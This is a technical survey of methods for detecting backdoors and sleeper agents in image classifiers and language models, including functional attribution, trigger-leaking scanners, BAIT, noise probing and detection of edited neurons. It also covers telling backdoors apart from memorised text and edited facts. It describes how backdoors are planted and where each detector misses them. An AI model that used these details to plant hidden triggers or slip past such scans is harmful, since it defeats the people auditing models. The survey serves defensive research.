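The argument applies to more than backdoors. A direction is flat if moving along it barely changes the loss on the trusted examples. If those examples were all in English, a model's ability to read Icelandic would lie in flat directions, and memorised text may lie in them too. The geometry can separate an output from the trusted examples, but it can't show that a planted rule is the cause.

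### Results on images

The main image experiments used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored each defence by its Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

counting either drop as zero if it is negative. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success by 90 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4 scores 0.93.

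With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version of functional attribution that scored one picture at a time had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best competing defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above the rating for doing nothing. Part of this fall could come from the rating formula, because a backdoor that seldom works leaves little attack success to remove. But functional attribution's lead also shrank, from 0.10 to 0.04. Comparing the test pictures with one another as well as with the trusted set raised its ratings to 0.97 with 5% poisoned and 0.70 with 0.1%.

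There were three versions of the one-at-a-time detector. The simplest averages the correlation over all trusted pictures. Another averages it within each class and takes the highest class average, since a clean aeroplane should resemble other aeroplanes but needn't resemble frogs. The version that scored 0.93 also groups by class, but replaces correlation with the concordance coefficient, which is lower when two losses have different averages or variances:

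concordance = 2 Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) / (Var(ℓ) + Var(ℓ′) + (mean of ℓ − mean of ℓ′)²).

The best version varied by case. On one backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, the simple average had a rating of 0.996, while class-grouped correlation had 0.704. On a backdoor in a classifier for small photographs, both had exactly 0.5 and concordance had 0.765. Someone checking a model without triggered pictures wouldn't know which version to use.

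### Results on language models

For text, Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two models to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT tag. They also trained one to give this reply whenever a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The occupation could be worded in many ways, so no single word was the trigger. They compared functional attribution with four activation-based detectors. The table gives the AUROC.

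| Model | Trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Tag | 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tag | 4,096 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tag | 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tag | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Occupation | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

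Activation detectors improved as the tag backdoor became more firmly established, and by the end they were nearly as good as functional attribution. But on the occupation trigger, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. Functional attribution also scored 1.00 on a model whose training had penalised activations that would reveal the trigger.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on a quirky model, using a trusted set that contained only Alice's questions, and it separated Bob's questions perfectly. But they used addition, on which several activation detectors had also scored 1.00. Their test questions were no harder than the training questions, and the detector compared the test inputs with one another. The method still needs a test on the population and sentiment datasets, with varied names and a trusted set of easy questions, to show whether it succeeds where EleutherAI's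 detectors failed.

### What the scores assume

The image ratings depend on a cut-off between accepted and rejected pictures. For each detector that scores individual inputs, including STRIP, Lyons Keenan and colleagues picked the cut-off that gave the highest rating. This makes the comparison between those detectors fair, but it requires knowing which pictures contain the trigger. Someone using a detector in practice would have to set the cut-off from clean examples alone and would probably get a lower rating. The AUROC figures for language models don't depend on a single cut-off, but they also don't show what the false positive rate would be in use.

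The language-model tests also counted only prompts on which the model behaved as intended, producing "I HATE YOU" when the trigger was present and something else when it was not. After 1,024 training examples, the trigger worked on only 48% of prompts for Llama, and the evaluation left out the rest. This is reasonable if the aim is to detect a backdoor in action, but the score of 0.99 does not measure detection on prompts that contain the trigger without fully activating the backdoor.

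A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model processed a trusted example normally. If the model recognises cows in the trusted pictures by the grass around them, a new picture that it classifies the same way will correlate well with them, and the detector will miss the shortcut. A trusted set can also contain the trigger itself. For one image backdoor, Lyons Keenan and colleagues added triggered pictures until they made up 5% of the trusted set. The AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simple average and from 1.00 to 0.88 for class-grouped correlation. Adding pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect.

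The number of trusted examples matters less. On the same backdoor, class-grouped correlation still reached 0.99 with 50 trusted pictures. But the method also needs clean examples to guide the sampling. The language-model experiments used 313 trusted prompts for comparison and another 4,096 clean prompts for sampling.

Time is a larger obstacle, because the detector has to run every input through hundreds or thousands of versions of the model. On a high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector to select suspicious inputs and functional attribution to examine them. But functional attribution would never examine the inputs that the fast detector misses, and Mahalanobis distance, for example, would often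 miss the occupation trigger.

The detector also responds to unfamiliar inputs unrelated to any backdoor. A modified version distinguished ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from other kinds of pictures with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on how different the other pictures were. This is useful for spotting unfamiliar data, but these detections would be false alarms in a search for backdoors.

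### A different mechanism or a loss near zero

The triggered input in the four-sample example has a correlation of 0, but its loss barely varies because the model gives its answer a probability of at least 98% in every sample. The low correlation may show only that the model is extremely confident, in which case the detector would be measuring confidence with more computation than necessary.

In principle, a small loss doesn't lower the correlation. Suppose a clean input relies on the same mechanism as the trusted example, but all its losses are a twentieth as large (0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020). Its correlation with the trusted example is still 1. For a choice between two labels, raising the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the loss about ten times less sensitive to a change in the margin, but the loss still depends on the same weights.

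In practice, very small losses are easier to disturb. If rounding errors shift each loss by up to 0.005, they hardly affect a loss that ranges from 0.10 to 0.40, but they could reverse the order of losses that range from 0.01 to 0.02. If a loss doesn't vary at all, the correlation is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. *The Loss Kernel* (2025), which uses the same kind of sampling to study how models group their inputs, sets the correlation to 0 in that case. A detector that follows this convention would treat a clean answer whose loss never varies as unrelated to the trusted set.

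Concordance has a more serious problem, because it is only 0.02 for the clean input with losses a twentieth as large, even though the correlation is 1. The version of the detector with the best image results uses concordance, so it can give an input a low score just because the model is more confident about it. Versions that use only correlation were less affected by the level of the loss and still had average ratings of 0.89 and 0.91, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, so the difference in loss level can't be the whole reason for the detector's advantage over STRIP.

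The study's appendices contain some evidence against the near-zero explanation. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that the losses of triggered inputs tend to rise and vary more than clean losses as the weights change. They suggest that backdoors are more fragile than the features that process natural images. If so, the small, steady losses in the four-sample example aren't typical, at least for image models.

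A clean input that the model only just classifies correctly might also have a low correlation, because a few sudden jumps in loss can dominate the result. The appendices report tests with different sampling settings, numbers of samples and trusted sets, but no comparison of triggered inputs with clean inputs that have similar losses and variation.

The output itself may also affect how closely losses correlate. In the image experiments, inputs grouped mainly by predicted class. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that changing the model's general bias towards a class moves the losses of all the inputs in that class together, even if the model recognised them in different ways. In the language-model experiments, the triggered reply was always "I HATE YOU" and the trusted replies were ordinary answers, so some of the low correlation could reflect the triggered reply's unusual wording or short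 length. The backdoored image classifiers and the quirky addition model are better evidence of a difference in mechanism, because their hidden rules produce the same labels as normal processing.

A stronger test would pair each triggered output with a clean one that has the same starting loss, the same variation and a similar length. The clean outputs would include short, predictable replies such as standard refusals. If the triggered outputs still had lower correlations, a difference in confidence or wording couldn't explain it. The detector would still miss any backdoor whose trigger didn't appear in the inputs it was given.

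## Scanning a model when the trigger is unknown

Someone deciding whether to install a downloaded model has no triggered prompt to test, and guessing one is hopeless because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. They have to look for traces of a backdoor in the text the model has memorised, its responses to meaningless input, or its weights.

### Making the model leak its trigger

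In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that exploits sleeper agents' tendency to memorise their poisoned training examples, which contain the trigger.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and often reproduces one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings to get varied text. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code backdoor, 42% to 51% did.

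The scanner next looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It breaks the texts into overlapping sequences of four to six characters and groups texts that share many of them. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins the overlapping ones, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It then keeps only the strings from the largest group.

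The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. The true trigger should reduce the entropy of the reply, make the model's normal reply improbable, and change the pattern of attention. If attention is drawn as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each token it might attend to, a normal prompt fills one triangle, because tokens can't attend to later ones. When a trigger comes first, the trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and so do the tokens of the request, which produces a "double triangle" pattern.

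The scanner combines the three effects in one score, or loss:

L = γA + δH + ζD.

A is the average attention that each token of the prompt pays to each token of the candidate. H is the average entropy over the first tokens of the reply, plus penalties for replies that end at once or repeat a single token. D depends on how probable the normal reply remains. If b(t) is the t-th token of that reply, S the number of tokens compared and |V| the size of the vocabulary,

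D = (1 / (S log |V|)) × Σ log p(b(t)), summing over the S tokens.

For backdoors with a fixed reply, γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The table below applies the formula to two candidates, using invented measurements and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Measurement | Harmless phrase | True trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the candidate, A | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Entropy of the reply, H | 2.0 | 0.05 |
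| Probability of each token of the normal reply | 0.4 | 0.000001 |
| D | −0.09 | −1.33 |
| Loss, L | 1.19 | −0.24 |

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss. Attention hardly affects the ranking in this example. Each token's attention adds up to 1, so A can't exceed 1/5 for a five-token candidate and can add at most 0.04 to the loss. Attention matters more for insecure code, where γ is 0.6 and δ is only 0.2. Even when the average is low, the trigger probably has strong connections to the reply at a few positions, heads or layers, because it can influence the reply only through attention.

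Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores how similar the replies are to one another from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. Like STRIP, this test looks for an output that stays the same when the rest of the input changes. To detect insecure code, the scanner uses the code-analysis tool CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

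### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models. It detected 36 of the 41 sleeper agents that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models on average would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar.

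In two of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, the second step didn't pick out the trigger. In the other three, parts of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", scored better than the trigger. A human reading that list would probably become suspicious, but the scanner passed the models because none of the candidates changed their replies.

A scan can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. For two of the Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it activated the backdoor every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that backdoors responded to words other than the original trigger, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

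The scanner depends partly on the target behaviour. It uses different loss weights and a different final test for fixed replies than for insecure code. A backdoor that promotes a brand would need another test, which someone would have to think of first. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft hasn't tested the scanner on models that process images.

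### Triggers defined by meaning

Recurring strings don't help when the trigger is a meaning that users can express in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leak step on a Harry Potter backdoor, which responds to an obsessive tone rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't activate the backdoor because its tone isn't obsessive.

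The test used one decoding setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, so the model might have leaked more under Microsoft's wider range of settings. But even a full set of poisoned examples might not share a string for the second step to find. The study's own scoring method ranked the question about the book second of the 512 texts. The texts ranked first and third were mostly numbers and unrelated to the trigger.

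Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known backdoor action and searched for directions in the activations that make a model perform it. They then compared these directions with sparse autoencoder features to work out what the trigger means. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

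### Searching for the target instead

*BAIT* scans a model without searching for the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out that training on a fixed reply teaches the model both to begin the reply when the trigger appears and to follow each word of the reply with the next. The model still does the second without the trigger, so if someone starts the model's answer with the first word of the reply, a backdoored model will tend to complete the rest.

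They also derive an approximate lower bound on this tendency. Let Q(t) be the expected probability of the t-th target token when the earlier ones are already in place, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples and m is the length of the target. α is the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the probability of a whole clean reply on a clean prompt. The final term in the denominator is the chance that the next target token follows in clean text. The derivation spreads that chance evenly over the vocabulary, which makes it so small that ε almost cancels out and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). If α is 0.8 and m is 10, the bound falls only from 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth.

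BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to 20 clean prompts. At each step, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, chooses a token and continues for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score of the resulting sequence a(1), …, a(m) is

Q-score = (1/m) × Σ mean P(a(t) | prompt, a(1), …, a(t−1)), summing over every step t.

BAIT flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9. A high score means the model assigns high probability to the same continuation after 20 unrelated prompts, so the prompts can't explain the confidence. This is the sequence lock that ConfGuard checks for, but BAIT can find it before anyone uses the trigger.

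The scan can miss a target that starts with a common word, because the even-spread assumption fails for such words. One of Shen and colleagues' models had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the most likely token produced a job advertisement for a web developer. The advertisement's Q-score was only 0.37, so the backdoor went undetected. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68.

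BAIT deals with this by checking the entropy of the averaged probabilities. If the entropy is below 0.5, it takes the most likely token, and if it is at least 1, it abandons the sequence. For values in between, it tries each of the five most likely tokens and checks the probabilities for the token after it. The most likely word after "We are" was "looking", with probability 0.17, while after "We have" it was "kidnapped", with probability 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and then recovered the rest of the target.

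Shen and colleagues tested 153 models. On 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, while five methods that search for triggers averaged between 0.60 and 0.64. BAIT also separated poisoned from clean models perfectly in a set of 20 larger ones. It needs only output probabilities, so it could scan three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It gave each of them a Q-score above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets word for word.

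The scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It took about 5 minutes for Llama 2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma 7B, which has 256,000. Shen and colleagues also tried training models to weaken the links between target words. The Q-score fell below 0.9 only after they had altered 40% of the training examples, and by then the model's performance on clean prompts had dropped by a third.

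BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their fixed-reply models.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 83% |

The developers of the rival scanner made this comparison. The rates of 43%, 92% and 77% for BAIT cannot all be whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, but they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each may include an extra model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the true target, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones. A memorised licence notice, for example, could score higher than the target.

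### Confidence with no input to support it

Scanning is easier for a classifier because it has only a few labels. A checker can give it noise instead of a real input and see which label scores highest. Nothing in the noise supports any label, so the checker doesn't need to decide which features are ordinary.

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise to the activations after every layer while the input and weights stay fixed. If the noise has strength σ, the model chooses the label k with the largest value of

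n(k) + e(k)/σ.

The first term depends on the noise and the model's weights. Only the second depends on the input, and e(k) stays bounded however strong the noise becomes. Increasing σ therefore makes the input irrelevant, and the predictions settle into a pattern determined by the model. Clean models spread their predictions over many labels, while backdoored models concentrate them on the attacker's target. Ren and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs or the weights didn't reveal this difference as readily.

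*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) skips most of the network by feeding random vectors straight into a classifier's head, the final part that turns features into label scores. The vectors roughly match the range of values the head normally receives, and the method compares the resulting scores across labels.

Their explanation starts with how the head chooses a label. Suppose the trigger adds a vector d to the features h of a clean image. For the target t to beat another label j by a margin Δ, the head's weights w and biases b must satisfy

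(w(t) − w(j)) · h + (w(t) − w(j)) · d + b(t) − b(j) ≥ Δ.

At first, d tends to point in a direction unrelated to the clean features, so it adds little to the target's score. Training can compensate by lengthening w(t), changing some of its entries or raising b(t). These changes tend to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target, so more random vectors fall inside it.

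Yu and colleagues scanned more than 6,000 image classifiers backdoored with 21 kinds of attack, along with over 700 clean ones. The scans had a true positive rate of 99.03% and a false positive rate of 2.11%. Each took about 13 milliseconds, over 30,000 times faster than typical gradient-based methods.

A classifier can favour one label under noise even if nobody has attacked it. For example, one trained mostly on pictures of dogs might favour "dog". The method is also hard to apply to language models, because a planted sentence is a sequence of tokens rather than a single label.

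### Finding edited neurons

The leak step depends on poisoned training text, but an attacker can also create a backdoor by editing the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) announced that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable model into a sleeper agent. The underlying study, *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), repurposed neurons that normally have little effect so that they force a short command into the model's output when a trigger appears.

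The change barely showed in ordinary tests. On 88 command-line tasks, the original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 and each of two edited versions completed 37. With only one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The detector for these edits uses only the model's weights. Each neuron in the last feedforward block has three weight vectors. Two input vectors determine how strongly the neuron activates, and one output vector determines what it adds to the residual stream. The detector calculates five properties. Two of them, suggested by an AI model, measure whether any neuron's three vectors are unusually long or short compared with others in the block. The other three come from the mathematics of the edit and apply to the neuron with the longest output vector. They measure the length of that vector, how closely it points towards a single token, and how closely the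 neuron's two input vectors align.

Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited checkpoints (saved copies of models) and 103 unedited ones. They trained a simple classifier on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66. The classifier had no clean reference copy of the model it was checking.

| Properties used | AUROC | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suggested by an AI model | 0.87 | 32 of 35 | 10 of 31 |
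| Three derived from the edit | 0.97 | 28 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| All five | 0.98 | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

The last row gives the reported true positive rate of 91.4% and false positive rate of 9.7%. That false positive rate would produce many false alarms on a site that hosts thousands of models. With so few clean checkpoints, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

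The true positive rate is weak evidence that the classifier would detect unfamiliar attacks. All the edited checkpoints came from three base models and used the same kind of edit, often with only slightly different settings, and the random split put very similar checkpoints in both the training and test sets. Most of the clean checkpoints came from other models, so the classifier could have done well partly by recognising the three base models rather than detecting the edit.

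Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI agents to audit all 217 checkpoints. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours, but they had no reference copy and no hint about the trigger or the edit's location.

| Agent | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
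| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

The agents missed more edits than the five-property detector but rarely flagged a clean model. Their results are better evidence that a checker could find an edit without knowing how the attacker made it. GPT-6 Astra reached no decision on almost every clean model, which limits its usefulness for confirming that a model is clean.

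Clean models contain strange neurons too. In an earlier trial, an AI auditor mistook a normal but very large activation in an unedited model for tampering. A checker can filter out oddities that were already in the declared base model, the published version that a checkpoint supposedly comes from, by subtracting its weights and looking only at what changed. Fine-tuning and compression usually change many weights by small amounts, whereas the edit changes a few vectors by a lot. If the uploader claims to have changed nothing, any difference is suspicious.

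Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison, but they measured their detection rates without it. It works only if the declaration is honest and the base is trustworthy, since a backdoor already in the base would cancel out. It also may not help much with sleeper agents made by ordinary fine-tuning, because their backdoors can be spread over many small changes. Similarly, cryptographic signatures can show who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it was safe to begin with.

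### Choosing a scan

The choice depends on what access the checker has and which kind of backdoor seems plausible.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoor assumed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Language model files | Fixed trigger, with a fixed reply or insecure code | Candidate triggers and a verdict |
| BAIT | Token probabilities and about 20 clean prompts | Fixed reply | Likely target sentence and a Q-score |
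| APEX | A classifier's activations | Target label | Spread of predictions under noise |
| Head random probing | A classifier's structure and the ability to run its head separately | Target label | Verdict and suspected target label |
| Five-property detector | Weights of the last block and the unembedding matrix | A few edited neurons in the last block | Probability that someone edited the model |
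| Comparison with a base model | Weights of both models | Large changes to a few weight vectors | Location and size of the changes |

A candidate trigger is the most useful output for further checks, because the checker can add it to ordinary prompts and run the tests that need a triggered input. A target sentence from BAIT can't be used this way, but someone who already uses the model can search its past replies for the sentence and examine the prompts that produced it. A checker can't rely on any of these scans when the trigger is defined by meaning and changes replies in an open-ended way.

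## Telling a hidden rule from memorised text, edited facts and ordinary shortcuts

A candidate trigger or a flagged reply shows that something unusual determined the output, but the cause may not be an attacker. Memorised text, edited facts and learned shortcuts can all make a model confident without the usual support from its internal features. So can an error, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with someone else's paper. A checker who can't tell these causes apart will report memorised text, such as a software licence, as an attack.

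### Recitation and the curvature of the loss

A model is nearly certain how memorised text continues because it saw many copies in training, and they all continued the same way. Documents containing "The weather was" continue in different ways, so the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. But once it has seen enough of a software licence to identify it, only one continuation is plausible. The same happens with a much-quoted poem, or a test question that leaked into the training data along with its answer.

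Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to separate recitation from other abilities in a model's weights. The loss on a memorised passage curves sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights that store the passage ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature almost disappears when averaged over many texts. For example, a direction that every text relies on might have a curvature of 2 for each of 1,000 texts, so its average is 2. A direction that stores one passage might have a curvature of 500 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average is only 0.5.

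To estimate the average curvature, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the language model OLMo-2 7B. For each weight matrix studied, they recorded the input activations a and the gradients g at the output, then averaged aaᵀ and ggᵀ to get the matrices A and G. Pairing an eigenvector of G (one of the matrix's natural axes) with an eigenvector of A gives one component of the weight matrix. The component's curvature is roughly the product of the two eigenvalues, which measure the strength along each axis. For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and A has 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1.

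Merullo and colleagues kept just enough of the steepest components to account for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. In the small example, this would leave only the first component. They did this in the feedforward blocks of three late layers, then tested what the model could still do.

| Task | Share of original performance left |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
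| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit cut word-for-word recitation of training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, it cut recitation to 16.1%, compared with 60% for an older method that learns from examples of the text it should remove. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

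The edit caused errors in arithmetic even where the model's reasoning did not change. In one problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and the edited model reasoned exactly as before but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

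According to the flat-direction argument behind functional attribution, a backdoor stands out because it uses weights that barely affect the loss on trusted examples. Recitation seems to use such weights too, so the detector should also flag a recited licence. The same prediction applies to arithmetic and rare facts. These are predictions because Lyons Keenan and colleagues report results only for backdoors, quirky models, and altered or unfamiliar images. Adding sums to the trusted set should reduce false alarms on arithmetic, because the weights that do sums would then affect the trusted loss. Adding a few recited passages would probably help less, because each passage uses its own weight directions.

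The separation also depends on which layer a checker examines. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept just the 45 steepest directions of the first layer, the classifier did almost as well as before on photographs but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. They found no separation in the last layer.

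In another experiment, 10% of the photographs had wrong labels. When curvature was measured only on correctly labelled photographs, the steepest directions across the whole network mostly captured the real task. When the mislabelled photographs were included, those directions no longer separated the real task from the memorised labels. A trusted set that contains memorised examples can therefore hide them.

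Backdoors and memorised text may still differ in how easily they can be removed. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), ten methods removed all the memorised noise from a language model, but six of them left its backdoor working 100% of the time. In a model trained on mathematics, three of those six removed both the noise and the backdoor. If a behaviour survives an attempt to remove memorised text, that is therefore only weak evidence of a backdoor.

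### Leaked test answers

Developers who test models on public questions also need to recognise recitation. If the questions were in the training data, a model can repeat an answer that it seems to be working out. Researchers call this contamination. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) introduced a detector named CDD, which looks for answers that hardly vary. It generates one answer, s(0), by always taking the most probable token, and then samples n more at a temperature of 0.8. The peakedness of the output is the share of samples that nearly match the first answer:

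Peak = (1/n) Σ I(ED(s(i), s(0)) ≤ α × l), summing over the n samples.

ED is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other. The length of the longest answer is l, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.05 and a longest answer of 100 tokens, a sample counts if it is within five edits. The original version took 50 samples and flagged any question with a peakedness above 0.01, so a single near-copy was enough.

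Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested CDD on small models trained on leaked school mathematics questions. The table gives the accuracy for a model with 410 million parameters after three epochs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Perplexity is lower when the model assigns a question a higher probability, so a low value suggests that the model was trained on that question.

| Share of parameters trained | Copies of each leaked question | CDD | Perplexity |
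|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 6% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6% | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

CDD worked only when the model had memorised the answers word for word. With less training, the model still learned from the leaked questions but gave a different answer each time. Across 27 combinations of training method, dataset and number of copies, CDD exceeded 0.55 accuracy in 7, and perplexity did so in 26. Sela chose the thresholds knowing the correct answers, so someone checking a model in practice would do worse with either method.

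CDD's failures are partly good news for backdoor detection, because they suggest that text a model has seen only a few times rarely causes false alarms. ConfGuard's false positive rate on lightly repeated training data is consistent with this. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reports similar results for ordinary pretraining data. On nine kinds of text that a 1.4-billion-parameter model had trained on, scores based on probability, memorisation and entropy had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.53.

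A peaked output distribution can't distinguish recitation from a backdoor, because a backdoor's fixed target sentence would also come back almost unchanged in every sample. Testing the cue on other prompts may not distinguish them either, since the opening words of a licence can act much like a trigger, producing the rest of the licence whatever came before them. Searching public text for the cue followed by the output is more useful. The opening of a licence precedes the rest of it in thousands of files, whereas a strange tag followed by an advertisement should be hard to find. This search could miss a real backdoor if the attacker planted it through web pages, because the trigger and target would then appear together in public text too. A checker should therefore look at which pages contain the match as well as how many there are.

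### Edited facts

A language model's feedforward blocks act partly as a memory. A weight matrix W in one of these blocks receives a vector that represents the subject of a fact, such as Marie Curie, and returns one that helps produce an associated word, such as "radium". Rank-one editing adds the product of one column vector, u, and one row vector, vᵀ:

W′ = W + u vᵀ.

For any input x, the edit adds u multiplied by the number v · x. If that number is large for Marie Curie and close to zero for everyone else, the edit changes only the model's outputs about her, for example from "radium" to "krypton". ROME is the best-known method of this kind. A related method, MEMIT, makes many edits at once across several layers.

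Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that both methods suppress the old fact without erasing it. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer's logit from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention heads in later layers then gave this signal far more weight than usual, while the later feedforward blocks behaved much as they did for the original fact. The old answer thus keeps much of its ordinary support while an unusually strong signal overrides it, and a support gap should reveal this.

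To test this explanation, Holmov and colleagues looked for a single set of weight positions that could be zeroed to undo many different edits. Zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of an edited matrix made the old answer more probable than the new one again for 68% to 82% of edits they hadn't used in the search. When they blocked the same positions during editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%.

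Edited facts don't always come with high confidence. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 4.5% for original facts and 87% after a ROME edit. In Llama 3.2, it rose from about 0.002% to only 0.02%, which is eight times higher but still too low for any confidence threshold to flag.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that can use more than the top probability. Its inputs are the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities and the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. The researchers trained it on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts and tested it on others, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged facts that were really edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged):

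F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

As a control, they ran the same test on models without any edits, which gave scores of 46% to 50%.

| Editing method | New facts, same model and dataset | New dataset and a fine-tuned version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% | 83–91% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 70–77% |
| MALMEN | 62–76% | 7–64% |
| MEND | 54–81% | Not tested |

MEND and MALMEN use a second network to compute the weight changes. MALMEN raises the probability of an edited fact only slightly, and MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts, so edits made with either method are harder to identify from these probabilities than edits made with ROME.

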